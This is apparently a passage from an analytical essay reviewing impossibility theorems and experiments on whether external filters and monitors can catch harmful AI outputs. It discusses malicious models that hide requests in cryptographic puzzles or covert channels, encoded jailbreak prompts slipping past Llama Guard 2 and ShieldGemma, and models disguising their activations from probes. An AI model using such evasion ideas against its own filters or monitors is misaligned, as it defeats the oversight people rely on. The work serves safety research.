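The theorem also applies to only some models. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Gluch, that every honest model has a malicious replacement that defeats fast filters. That doesn't make the honest model vulnerable. Ball and colleagues answer that an outside body without access to models' internals needs a filter that works for every model, so one counterexample is enough. This is convincing if a regulator wants one filter for the whole industry, but much less so for Anthropic,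 which trains the models that its filters guard.

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, object that the constructed model and the constructed standard of harm communicate through a covert channel. This violates their requirement of completeness, that a system should behave as specified when nobody is attacking it. They also prove that if a generator and a filter each do their own part completely and securely, the combination is complete and secure too.

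The two papers are compatible because Villa and colleagues assume a working filter, while Ball and colleagues ask whether one must exist. Villa and colleagues cite the impossibility result when they suggest that a good filter may have to be about as complex as the generator.

Experiments haven't settled how much this matters in practice. Ball and colleagues tested two small filters from 2024 on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts when they were unencoded and 66% to 88% when they were written in simple codes. ShieldGemma let through 79% unencoded and 78% to 92% encoded. Both filters were clearly weak. But text in a simple code looks odd, and a filter could reject anything it can't decode, whereas the theorem is about requests that look entirely ordinary.

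Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, report that giving filters more queries reduced harmful answers at first, but the rate then levelled off above zero. They identified harmful answers mainly by keywords, so the remaining rate could partly reflect measurement errors. The filters may also have failed for reasons unrelated to cryptography.

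### Rules that are easy to check

Ball and colleagues concede that a filter on answers is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise in an answer. For example, a disguised request might get the assistant to book a $2,400 flight, but a program that reads the fare from the booking would still block it under the company's $2,000 limit. A message hidden in the itinerary's wording would not change the fare.

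The second theorem also doesn't apply to most personal preferences. If a traveller can tell within a minute of reading an itinerary that she dislikes it, her standard can't depend on a puzzle that would take a computer centuries to solve. A verifier may still predict her tastes badly, but for ordinary reasons such as too few examples or inconsistent choices.

Some safety rules are harder to check because they depend on consequences. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that certain clients be excluded. Judging such a plan may take a lot of work, but that doesn't prove that no efficient filter can do it. The theorem also doesn't show that any such everyday rule is as hard to check as the constructed one.

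### Whether intelligence and judgment can be separate

The 2025 paper's theorems support the claim that a filter that can't see inside a model can't be both much faster than the model and guaranteed to work on every possible model. The paper draws a broader conclusion, that an aligned system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. Quanta Magazine also goes further than the theorems, saying the results should hold for any filter-based system, including future ones.

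A separate filter with as much computing power as the model could still filter requests. Marinov and Fitzgerald give the usual reasons for setting this case aside. The company could use such a filter in place of the untrusted model, and it would also have to make sure the filter itself was aligned. The first reason is weak, because a verifier can need as much computing power as a generator without being able to do the generator's job. The second is a real problem, though a filter that only answers yes or no has fewer ways to do harm.

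Ball and colleagues use their result against a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others to monitor AI agents with "Scientist AIs", which would explain the world without pursuing goals. They argue that even a monitor stronger than the agent could miss dangerous answers. That follows if the agent is as hostile as the one in the proof, but the monitor might still catch most of the dangerous answers that real agents write.

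The 2026 version drops intelligence and judgment from its title and moves the argument to an appendix. Ball and colleagues conclude instead that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. The theorems don't quite establish this either. The first applies only if the filter is far weaker than the model, so it doesn't show that a filter with half the model's computing power would fail. The second shows that even a filter with more computing power than the model can fail, so matching the model's resources doesn't guarantee that a filter will work.

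### Why verifiers can still be learned

The theorems of Balcan and colleagues assume realizability and an oracle, and they place no limit on computing time.

Suppose a learner has two candidate verifiers. One accepts every answer, and the other rejects answers that contain a locked harmful message. When the oracle labels one such answer harmful, the learner knows that the second verifier is right. It has learned the rule after one mistake, as the theory predicts. But to apply the rule to the next answer, it would have to solve a puzzle that is infeasible for any computer.

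The developer could restrict the class to verifiers that run quickly, but then no candidate would agree with the oracle on every answer, so realizability would fail. The learned verifier could do only about as well as the best candidate, which would be wrong about half the time if half of the answers contained hidden harm.

Filtering disguised requests is less hopeless, because the model has to be able to unlock them. If the class of verifiers included ones as slow as the model, it could contain a correct one, and the impossibility theorem wouldn't apply.

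Marinov and Fitzgerald also describe a positive theorem from 2020 by Goldwasser, who co-wrote the impossibility proof, and others. It concerns a classifier that, like the always-sound verifier, commits itself only when all the candidates that fit the training data agree. Under realizability, any answer it gives is correct, even on hostile inputs.

### Filters that see inside the model

The proof assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals, which is not true of filters such as Anthropic's activation probe. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes external guards as the best option for anyone with only black-box access to a model, but unable to observe what happens inside it.

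This access could help a lot against the model in the first theorem, which unlocks the hidden request and then answers it as if the user had asked openly. At that point, the model's activations might resemble those for the plain harmful request, which a probe could detect. The probe wouldn't have to solve the puzzle because the model would already have solved it, so the filter's lack of speed would matter much less.

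The theorem doesn't apply to such a filter, but that doesn't prove the filter works. Someone who builds a malicious model could also try to make its activations look harmless.

The theorem still applies to an outside auditor who receives only a model's text. Ball and colleagues therefore recommend that government auditors get access to models' internals, including their weights.
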